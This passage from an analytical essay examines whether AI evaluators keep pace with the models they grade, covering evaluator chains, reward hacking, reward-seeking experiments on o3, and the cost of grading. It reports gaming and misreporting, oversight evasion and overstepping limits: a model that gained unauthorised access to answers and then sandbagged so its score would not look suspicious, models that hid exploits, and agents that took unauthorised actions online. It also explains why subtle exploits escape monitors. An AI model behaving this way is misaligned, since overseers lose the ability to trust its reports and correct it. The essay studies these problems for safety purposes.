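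The two cases start out almost alike, so a laboratory could not tell which it was in by measuring one generation. In the first case, using newer judges would not solve the problem. At a general ability of 1,000, a judge as able as the policy would still have a deficit of 200. The judge would need to be 100 points *more* able than the policy to get back to a 36% chance of success, and the laboratory with the strongest model has no such judge.

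The constant lag is also an assumption. If each policy's judge is its predecessor, the lag is the size of one generation's improvement. If both slopes are 1 and the lines start at the same height, doubling that improvement from 100 to 200 points also doubles the deficit. A laboratory could slow the deficit's growth by releasing smaller improvements more often, or by using an intermediate version of the new model as the judge.

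### The slopes in four games

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes from four games between language models: the party game Mafia, a debate before a judge, a search for hidden faults in code, and a simulated contest between an AI system and its monitor. The evaluator's task rating rose faster with general ability than the policy's in every game except the code search, where the policy's rose faster.

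Three of the four games therefore favour the evaluator in the long run, but the code game is more like grading software. Even there, the result is less worrying than the slopes suggest, because stronger models won more often as the policy mainly by having more of their programs meet the game's basic requirements. Among those programs, the evaluator was no more likely to miss a fault planted by a stronger model.

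The debate result fits the earlier hope that judges gain more from ability than debaters do. In the main test, the judges' ratings rose while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. The debaters' ratings stayed flat partly because of the design: each debate has one debater on the right side and one on the wrong side, and a stronger model gets better at arguing both. On one of the other three sets of questions, the judges' ratings hardly rose either.

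### A chain of evaluators

If a new policy is too far ahead of a trusted evaluator to be graded directly, intermediate models might bridge the gap. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then evaluates the next. The idea goes back at least to 2018, when Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes this as a sequence of increasingly capable reward models that help train increasingly powerful systems.

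Engels and colleagues calculate the chance that the whole chain succeeds by multiplying the chances for its steps. If the chain has more steps, each one covers a smaller gap and is more likely to succeed, but there are more steps that can fail. Five steps that each have a 90% chance of success give a 59% chance overall.

Suppose both slopes are 1, the final policy is 800 points more able than the first evaluator, and an evaluator has a 400-point advantage over a policy of equal general ability.

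| Steps | Deficit at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are much better than one here, but the chain still fails two times in three. Intermediate models help when the task favours the evaluator, as it does when checking is easier than doing. If an evaluator and a policy of equal ability had equal task ratings, the best chain would have just one step, because the evaluator would be more likely to lose than win each extra step.

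Using the slopes and starting heights from the four games, Engels and colleagues estimated the best chain's chance of success when the final policy is 400 points more able than the first evaluator. It was 9.4% in the simulated contest, 10.0% in the code game, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In all four games, the chance of success generally falls as the gap in ability grows.

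These figures are extrapolations, because the tested models spanned only 274 points of general ability, from 1,103 to 1,377, and no game had a 400-point difference between players. The estimates also assume that the lines stay straight beyond the tested range and that the steps fail independently. If a weakness passes from one evaluator to the next, failures would tend to occur together. If five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 90% of the time instead of 59%. But an early error could also make later ones more likely, and the chain would then succeed less often than the product of the steps' chances.

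### How far do games stand for grading?

The success rates above are not forecasts of how often training will succeed or go wrong. In the model, a chain fails if the evaluator loses once, whereas training uses a very large number of grades, in which random errors largely cancel out. An evaluator with a 36% chance of winning a game also would not necessarily grade 36% of answers correctly, because losing a game is different from giving a wrong grade.

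The policies in the games were also trying to win because their prompts told them to. In training, the reward matters more than the prompt. When Kenton and colleagues told a policy to give wrong answers, it did so at first but learned during training to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a policy with the normal prompt. Solving problems evidently earned reward reliably. The games may therefore exaggerate the danger on tasks where honest work is well rewarded.

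In another way, they may understate it, because the models in the games did not train against the evaluator they faced, while a policy in reinforcement learning gets thousands of updates against the same judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. If so, a judge could have the same deficit in every generation and still be exploited more because laboratories train each new policy for longer.

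The model also assumes that the difference between the two ratings determines the result. The earlier experiments with crossed pairs of judges and policies suggest that a judge's own quality may matter more. A task rating can capture some of that quality, since a judge with fewer exploitable errors would have a higher rating than another judge of the same general ability. But a single number cannot show whether the judge has one weakness that a policy could exploit every time.

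A laboratory can control some of what the model treats as given. The word limit in debate training changed the balance between critic and judge without changing the ability of either. In the model, this changes the starting height of a line. A critic that improves with the policy might also make the evaluator's slope steeper, because the judge would get better help in every generation. Kenton and colleagues tested only one policy with two versions of one judge, which is too little to estimate a slope.

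A more direct test would train a series of policies, each with its predecessor as the judge, and compare how much each judge overestimates its policy after similar amounts of training. Tasks with known answers would be enough for a first attempt. Running each generation with and without a critic would show whether debate slows the growth of the overestimate or only lowers it at the start.

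## Are evaluators in frontier training exploited more as models improve?

Outsiders can't train successive frontier models to measure how much each one exploits its evaluator, so they rely on independent tests and on *system cards*, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. These sources do not show a consistent trend. In 2025, OpenAI found far less deception in GPT-5 than in its predecessor o3 on the same tests. In 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. An experiment on o3 also suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it expects its grader to reward, and exploitation rates do not measure this dependence.

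### Reported rates in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides the clearest comparison. It measures deception, meaning answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, and does not measure reward hacking directly. The two are related because a false claim of success can earn a high reward from a grader that fails to check it, which OpenAI lists as one way models learn to deceive.

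The table also includes findings by Anthropic and METR, as summarised by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

| Date | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | Deceptive answers in three tests: obstructed coding tasks, broken browsing tools, missing images | 47%, 61%, 87% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | The same three tests | 17%, 11%, 9% |
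| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Deceptive answers in conversations typical of real use | No sign of a very large increase |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | A single incident | Gained unauthorised access to the answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | A monitor of the network's internal activity during training | Unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes |
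| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Probes of internal activity during training | Unspoken reasoning about graders increased |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's tests of agents | Highest detected cheating rate of any public model tested with that software |

Only the first two rows use the same tests, and there the rates fell by 64% to 90%. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks of the same three kinds and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. The results therefore show that this training worked on similar tasks, but are weaker evidence about other situations.

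The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a model declines questions that are ambiguous or have no answer. GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have, compared with 44% for o3, so it failed about a sixth less often. The new honesty may have carried over poorly, or the benchmark may be harder, since a model first has to notice that a question has no answer.

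### How a new test can look like a trend

OpenAI estimated deception differently for GPT-5.4. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations representative of GPT-5.2 traffic, had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last answer in each, and labeled the new answers automatically. It also counted two kinds of deception it had discovered in GPT-5.1.

Estimates of deception in ordinary use are valuable, but they aren't comparable with rates on tests designed to provoke it. Suppose a model deceives users in 10% of impossible tasks and never otherwise. If 1% of real requests are impossible, its rate in ordinary use is 0.1%. A developer who switched from testing on impossible tasks to measuring ordinary use would report a hundredfold drop even though the model hadn't changed.

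The graders behind these tests can also be wrong. OpenAI measures whether a monitor can tell from a model's written reasoning what the model is doing, and GPT-5.4 did clearly worse than GPT-5 on two groups of these tests. When OpenAI read the samples, much of the decline seemed to come from the grading. In one group, the model's reasoning openly used a hint and the monitor flagged it, but the grader found that the hint had no effect on the final answer and counted the flag as a false alarm. In the other group, the whole decline came from the scheming tests, one of three sets in that group. OpenAI will leave that set and the hint tests out of future system cards until it has improved them.

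METR's result is closer to reward hacking than OpenAI's deception rates are. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. This happened during an evaluation, so it shows that the model will try to exploit evaluators, but not how often such exploits succeeded in training.

### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

A low exploitation rate can mean that a model is trying to do what its developers want, or that it expects to be caught if it cheats. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would earn reward and acts on the conclusion. An agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race was reward hacking, though it had no concept of a grader. A model that could rig its unit tests, but refrains because a grader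 would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it.

The difference matters for the gap. A model that behaves well only because it predicts that a grader will check will stop when it predicts that the grader can't detect bad behavior, so it can be trusted only where its evaluator is reliable.

It is also hard to test for, because both kinds of model act alike when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, therefore taught models that the grader would reward something different from what the developer wanted. They could not just say this in the prompt, because models often suspected a test, and one wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

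Instead, they fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. These described what each party preferred but never how an AI model behaved, so that the model had nothing to imitate. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post on the same study, they define the measure as

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't − rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't

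Each rate comes from a separate copy of the model. For example, one copy learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and the other learns the reverse. If the first uses single marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the grader gap is 30 points.

The second party is essential because, with a single authority, a model that switched to the grader's style might just have been trying to please the user. In early trials, the researchers described only one authority's preferences, and models inferred that others shared them. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

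### Later versions sided more with the grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. For each of three harmless choices of coding style, they tested all six pairs drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Testing each pair in both directions took 36 fine-tuned copies of every version.

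Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Their preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. This suggests that the later versions had not merely become better at absorbing documents, since they should then have responded more strongly to all of the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

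They then gave the model a moral choice. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped this, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished. A second test, where the model was pressured to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. So a model's dependence on the grader can improve its behavior as well as worsen it. A grader that reliably rewards honesty could make such a model honest, at least where the model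 expects to be graded.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks they could pass by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, had apparently learned something broader than editing tests.

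### How far to trust the o3 result

The experiment shows that later versions changed their behaviour more in response to what they had learned about the grader. It does not show how often o3 fooled its graders in training, or how the released o3 behaves, since that model also had safety training. In tests designed to expose reward-seeking directly, the early and late versions had almost the same rates of talking about graders (30% to 32% of transcripts) and of taking actions aimed at the grader (39% to 42%), so a developer watching only those rates would have seen hardly any change.

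The finding also comes from a single run of a single model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat it on versions of Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 has presumably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, which could explain the difference. Højmark and colleagues also revised their documents many times before the results became reliable, and they caution that a null result on a new model may only mean that the setup was poor. I would treat the rise in o3 as real, but I would not yet assume that reinforcement learning generally causes it.

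### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offer a framework called *trait selection decomposition* for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It is meant to give researchers a common way to compare and test qualitative arguments. For example, Mallen and Shlegeris argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that gets it selected.

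A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in how common a trait is = step size × covariance of trait and reward

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers mention the grader, and these earn the reward 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. The covariance between mentioning the grader and earning the reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. With a step size of 1, the share of answers that mention the grader rises from 20% to 21.6%.

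A trait can spread without increasing reward itself, as long as it correlates with reward. In the paper's simulation, a policy chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. A hidden quality determines the chance of reward, and the trait tends to accompany that quality without affecting the reward. The growing attention to graders in o3 might have spread this way, alongside some other useful habit. In Claude Fable 5, this attention seems to have increased reward itself, because suppressing the network's internal representation of the grader lowered its training reward.

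Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes. If they are spread evenly over 10 environments, each environment gets 1,000 episodes, enough for the model to learn a separate trick for each. If they are spread over 1,000 environments, each gets only 10, and the model has little chance to learn a trick that works in just one. Guessing what the grader checks can increase reward in all 10,000 episodes in both cases.

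*Physics of RL* had reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model. If reward-seeking starts out rarer, enough extra variety can still make it dominant, and the amount required follows roughly a power law. If the exponent were 1, for example, reward-seeking that started out ten times rarer would require ten times the variety.

Developers often add environments partly to stop a policy relying on narrow tricks, but the prediction is that the policy may instead learn a more general habit of pleasing graders. However, pleasing graders and doing the task as intended both work in every environment, so variety favours both over narrow tricks. The reward differs between them only where the evaluator makes mistakes. If those mistakes are rare, training does little to encourage reward-seeking in particular, but also little to remove it once it has appeared.

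### Three explanations for a change in the rate

The reported rate of exploitation can change because the policy is stronger, its evaluators and environments are better, or the developer has trained the policy not to exploit flaws even when the evaluator would not detect the exploit.

A more capable model can exploit its evaluator more or less often, as in the small experiments. But the improvement from o3 to GPT-5 cannot come from solving more tasks honestly, because the tasks in OpenAI's three tests were impossible to complete as set. Both models took the same tests, so a change of test cannot explain it either. The remaining explanations are better grading in training and the rewards for admitting failure. These overlap, because rewarding honest admissions required a grader that could recognise them. The rewards are more likely to be the main cause, because they targeted the behaviour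 in the tests, but OpenAI did not publish results for a GPT-5 trained without them.

The o3 run included no safety training, so the growing dependence on the grader must have come from the rest of training. The public results do not separate the effect of the model's growing ability from the accumulated effect of its rewards. METR's finding for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with a stronger policy, weaker training against cheating, or flawed graders during training.

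Developers could better tell why exploitation fell by testing each new model in old environments with known flaws. If it fell because developers repaired the environments, the new model should exploit the old flaws as much as its predecessor did. If it fell because they trained against exploitation, the model should not exploit the flaws, even on tasks it cannot otherwise complete. If the model just became more skilled, it should exploit the flaws less on tasks it can now solve and continue to exploit them on the rest. The small experiments on judge quality were able to vary the judge and the policy separately, but no published comparison of frontier models does so.

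Even that test could give misleading results for a reward-seeking model, because the model might recognise an old environment as a test. Højmark and colleagues point to earlier work in which training against covert misbehaviour carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The model may have learned little more than when graders penalise misbehaviour.

### Exploitation that nobody detects

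Every reported rate leaves out the exploitation that the developer failed to notice. Ignoring false alarms,

reported rate = true rate × share detected

Suppose one model exploits its evaluator in 20% of episodes and a monitor catches 80% of these, for a reported rate of 16%. Its successor exploits the evaluator in 30% of episodes, but more subtly, and the monitor catches only 40% of these. The reported rate falls to 12% while the true rate rises by half. A better monitor can also raise the reported rate when the true rate is flat or falling, so some of GPT-5.6 Sol's record could reflect better detection.

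Missed cases are also unlikely to resemble the detected ones. If a developer penalises everything its monitor catches, training removes the detectable exploits first. A policy that starts with 80 detectable exploits and 20 undetectable ones could end with only the 20 undetectable ones and a reported rate of zero. Models can also hide exploitation on purpose, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

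Reading a model's reasoning helps, and models seem unable to disguise it easily. When OpenAI instructed GPT-5.4 to control some feature of its reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words, the model succeeded in only 0.3% of cases where the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. But a model's written reasoning can leave out relevant thoughts. In the episodes where Anthropic's monitor found that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

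A developer can estimate the share of exploits its monitor misses by planting known flaws in some environments and counting how many exploits of those flaws the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 40% of them and the measured exploit rate is 12%, the true rate is probably nearer 30%. The correction works only if the planted flaws are about as easy to spot as the real ones, and a developer can plant only the kinds of flaw it has already thought of.

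## Which way do costs and competition push laboratories?

Repeated readings, trained critics and fresh comparisons can all make an evaluator harder to fool, but each takes computation or expert time that a laboratory could use on the policy instead. The leading laboratories do not publish how they divide their budgets, but a rough count of arithmetic operations shows how much computation better grading would take. Statements from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of what the laboratories gain from it.

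### The price of a grade

A neural network uses about two operations per parameter to read or write one token. Training on a token takes about six, because the network also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. If a policy with N parameters writes an answer of T tokens and then trains on it, the cost is about 8NT operations. An evaluator with E parameters that reads the answer and writes R tokens of its own uses about 2E(T + R), and k judgments cost k times as much. Dividing the cost of grading by the cost of writing and training gives

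added cost of grading = k × (E/N) × (1 + R/T) / 4

| Evaluator | E/N | Judgments (k) | R/T | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, relative size as for InstructGPT | 1/29 | 1 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Reward model as large as the policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| Judge as large as the policy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 37.5% |
| Judge as large as the policy | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 300% |
| Judge a tenth of the policy's size | 0.1 | 8 | 0.5 | 30% |

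Grading an answer eight times with a judge the same size as the policy costs three times as much as writing the answer and training on it, so grading quadruples the total cost of the run.

The formula assumes dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, counting only the active parameters gives a better estimate. The formula also assumes that each judgment starts from scratch. If the eight judgments share one reading of the answer, they add 125% instead of 300%. The number of operations is only a rough guide to cost, because chips process input text much more efficiently than they generate output.

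Grading adds proportionally more compute when answers are short. A judge the same size as the policy adds 125% when it writes 2,000 tokens about a 500-token story, but only about 25% when it writes the same amount about an agent's 100,000-token attempt at a task. Hiding the policy's reasoning from the judge saves much more compute. If a policy reasons for 20,000 tokens and then gives a 1,000-token answer, a judge that reads only the answer and writes 2,000 tokens adds less than 4%. But that judge misses any sign in the reasoning that the policy was trying to fool it.

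A change of training method has already freed some computation. Proximal policy optimization, an older method, also trains a *value model*, which predicts how much reward an answer will receive. Yang and colleagues note that the value model is commonly about as large as the policy. Training it takes roughly 6NT operations, which adds 75%. Group relative policy optimization needs no value model, and the computation saved would be enough for two judgments at 37.5% each.

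How much these costs matter depends on the share of the training budget that goes to reinforcement learning. In an illustration from Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of pretraining for OpenAI's o1 and 10% for o3. At o1's level, eight judgments by an equal-sized judge would have raised the total cost of training by only 3%. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, the same judgments would raise the total by 150%. Training policies for longer therefore increases both the need for careful grading and the share of the budget it takes.

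### Reasons to pay for better grading

A laboratory can waste much of a training run if the policy learns to exploit its evaluator's errors. If true quality peaks a third of the way through, the remaining two-thirds of the computation either doesn't improve the policy or makes it worse, and the laboratory may have to repeat the run with a better evaluator.

Flawed training can also force a laboratory to stop. Anthropic joined OpenAI in temporarily halting some reinforcement learning after AI agents in testing environments took unauthorised actions on the internet, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents with its own models to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful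 actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A policy could learn that willingness from an evaluator that rewards finishing a task regardless of how the policy does it.

Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each combining tasks with a way of grading them. It has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Environments can have flaws unrelated to grading, so poor evaluators may explain only some of the damage. But a laboratory that has had to stop training has a strong reason to check its evaluators.

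Customers also give laboratories a reason to improve their evaluators. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding about fixes that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. Human feedback might have helped the agents correct some of these fixes, but a laboratory that trained only against such tests would reward a lot of work that its customers would reject.

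Progress on open-ended work depends even more on grading. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* is an interview recorded soon after GPT-5.5 came out in 2026. Dubois, who co-leads OpenAI's Post-training Frontiers team, says OpenAI first trained its reasoning models mainly on problems with checkable answers and has since adapted the same methods to ordinary work. A large part of the team now works on AI judges, which Dubois considers critical because better models make better teachers for other models.

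OpenAI can use much the same methods to test a model and to train it, so work on judges helps with both. It also has to keep building new tests, because once researchers can generate test questions, they can generate similar training data, and the model soon does so well that the test no longer reveals much.

These incentives are weaker for errors that nobody notices. Dubois says that models improve fastest where many people care about the output and scrutinise it. OpenAI's staff use the models to write code every day, so they see the faults, but they find it much harder to spot faults in a legal answer. Customers who cannot tell a sound legal memo from a merely persuasive one will not complain about the errors either.

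### Reasons to economise

Cheaper grading leaves more money for training. Suppose a laboratory grades each answer eight times with a judge the same size as the policy, then switches to a single judgment from a judge a tenth of that size. Both judges write half as much as they read. The total cost per answer falls from 4 times what it would cost without grading to 1.04 times, so the laboratory can train on 3.9 times as many answers with the same budget.

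By Ord's figures, OpenAI's reasoning models needed about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to go from 20% to 80% on a mathematics benchmark, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, training 3.9 times as much might add about 9 points. But those models trained largely on problems with checkable answers. Under a weak judge, the extra training may instead lead to overoptimization. The judge's score rises whether or not the policy improves, so spending less on the judge can look successful for a long time.

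Public comparisons credit laboratories for their policies, not their evaluators. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November and December 2026 cover their models' text prediction and capabilities, but not how well their graders work. A better evaluator therefore improves a laboratory's reputation only if it visibly improves the policy. Dubois describes a similar bias among researchers, who tend to assume that more training is the best way to improve a model. Dubois thinks this is starting to change, but that work on evaluation still gets less attention than it deserves.

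Programs that check answers are cheap and reliable, so laboratories put more effort into tasks that these programs can check. JetBrains used no other kind of evaluator for its Mellum 2 models. Dubois cites cybersecurity as a field that has improved enormously because a tester can immediately try out a vulnerability that a model reports.

The focus of laboratories' training seems to affect where models improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on several measures from about when developers began using more reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such conditions. WeirdML also requires code, which programs can check, so the result is evidence about the focus of training and not about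 which tasks programs can check.

Expert graders are expensive. Those who graded solutions for Hard2Verify spent an average of more than two and a half hours on each. At that rate, grading a million answers would take 1,250 people a full year, and a long training run can produce more than a million. Yang and colleagues point out that human evaluation costs more as models reason for longer and take more steps. Dubois adds that fewer people can judge specialised work accurately as models overtake most humans. Laboratories can still afford to have experts write rubrics and audit samples, but not to have them grade every answer.

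Overall, competition probably pushes laboratories to spend more on evaluators as they move into open-ended work, because they cannot sell much of that work without some way to improve it. But competition mainly rewards a laboratory for correcting errors that show up in test scores or that customers notice. If a policy learns to make other errors, its developer loses little until those errors cause a problem.

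### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A laboratory can improve its policy through better pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, or through more reinforcement learning. Better pretraining should improve both the policy and its judge if they start from the same pretrained model. More reinforcement learning improves the policy but also optimizes it harder against the judge.

In an invented example, better pretraining raises a policy's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.69 and its judge's AUC from 0.80 to 0.90. The evaluator lead stays at about 1.4. If the laboratory then raises the policy's accuracy to 0.85 with reinforcement learning and leaves the judge unchanged, the lead falls to about 0.5. In practice, better pretraining may not help both equally. If a laboratory keeps using an old judge, better pretraining improves only the policy.

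Reinforcement learning can also help a judge that a laboratory builds from the trained policy. Ord argues that the first reasoning models improved mostly because they were allowed to write much longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in one comparison, and that reinforcement learning had taught them to use the extra length well. A judge built from such a model can also reason for longer, while a judge frozen before the training run has to grade the improved policy without gaining this ability.

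Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to training after pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series as built on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. The table shows how much models could improve with little change in pretraining. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and figures from Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A lower loss means the pretrained model predicts text better.

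| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o because of better pretraining, while o3 scored 22 points higher (149 against 127) because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A judge built on the pretrained model alone would have had the same starting point throughout that 22-point gain, so it would have needed its own training to keep up.

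### Has pretraining taken over?

The balance may have changed in 2026. OpenAI published the loss of 13 pretrained models on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct next token. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) estimates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and has risen by about 17% a year since.

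The faster pace may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The recent improvement would then be partly catching up. Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it.

Broader capability has not accelerated in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports that two capability indices followed their earlier trends while OpenAI's loss departed from its own trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. If so, a lower loss may not proportionally improve long reasoning in either a policy or a judge.

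Reinforcement learning has limits too. Ord estimates that once it uses as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5, because (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that laboratories had little room left to expand it without large increases in cost. That calculation does not account for better training methods, which can achieve more with the same computation. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for training, far less than outsiders had assumed, because algorithms had improved. Laboratories may therefore be able to optimize policies considerably further than Ord expected.

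### A limit on pretraining

Voluntary limits could also shift the balance between the two stages. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In a December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the data but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all (Kaplan, 2026).

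A limit on loss alone could lead laboratories to use smaller pretrained models and optimize them more heavily, according to Faisal's account of Kaplan's argument. This would be bad for evaluators, because the pretrained model that a judge shares with its policy would stop improving while optimization against the judge increased. Pausing reinforcement learning, as both companies did in 2026, stops that optimization and gives developers time to repair the graders.

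Pachocki's proposal includes a partial remedy. If laboratories had to improve their monitoring before crossing each limit, better evaluators would let them advance sooner. Whether this incentive would outweigh the shift to reinforcement learning depends on how demanding the milestones were and whether monitoring a finished model required the same skills as grading it in training.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises another of Anthropic's objections, that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. This would weaken the limit but might not widen the gap, since laboratories could use those methods to train judges as well as policies.

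Kaplan would add other measures, including a model's overall capability after training and its ability to evade monitors. An evasion score would depend on the strength of the monitor as well as the policy, so laboratories that published it would have a competitive reason to improve the monitor.

### Grading that laboratories could do but don't

A laboratory may use a weak evaluator in a training run even though it could have built a better one. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish three aspects of oversight of AI research and development, which includes grading. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the work needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff and tools. *Oversight achieved* is how much takes place. They define the oversight gap as demand minus oversight achieved, and stress that cost or negligence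 can leave capacity unused.

Suppose training works as intended only if the grader catches 90% of wrong answers. The laboratory's best method, eight readings by its strongest model, catches 80%. To save money, the laboratory instead uses one reading by a small judge model, which catches 55%. The oversight gap is 35 percentage points. The laboratory could close 25 of those points by spending more, and only the other 10 are beyond its ability.

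Most of the experiments on larger judges, repeated readings and debate show what a laboratory could achieve if it paid for these methods in every run. To forecast the gap, we also need to consider whether laboratories will pay for them, which depends on the costs and incentives above.

Automating AI research could change all three quantities. AI agents can produce more code and experiments in a day than human researchers, so demand for grading rises. Demand also rises if models behave differently when they recognise a test, because graders then need more realistic environments, which presumably cost more to build. METR found in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looks fake.

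Oversight capacity could rise or fall. Chan and colleagues expect AI to speed up the development of oversight tools, and AI agents leave detailed logs and can work under constant monitoring that would be impractical or unacceptable for people. But humans may struggle to understand the results of automated research, and researchers who delegate most of the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Automation would also free some time for oversight, but Chan and colleagues note that researchers might use it to make models more capable instead, which could further increase the demand for oversight.

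Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how they divide computation between activities, how researchers spend their time, and how often oversight fails to catch errors. For grading, a laboratory could report the share of reinforcement learning computation that goes to its evaluators. It could also use its best method to regrade a random sample of answers from an old run. If this catches errors that the original grader missed, the laboratory could have avoided them by spending more on grading. If experts then find further errors in the same sample, those are errors that even the laboratory's best method missed.
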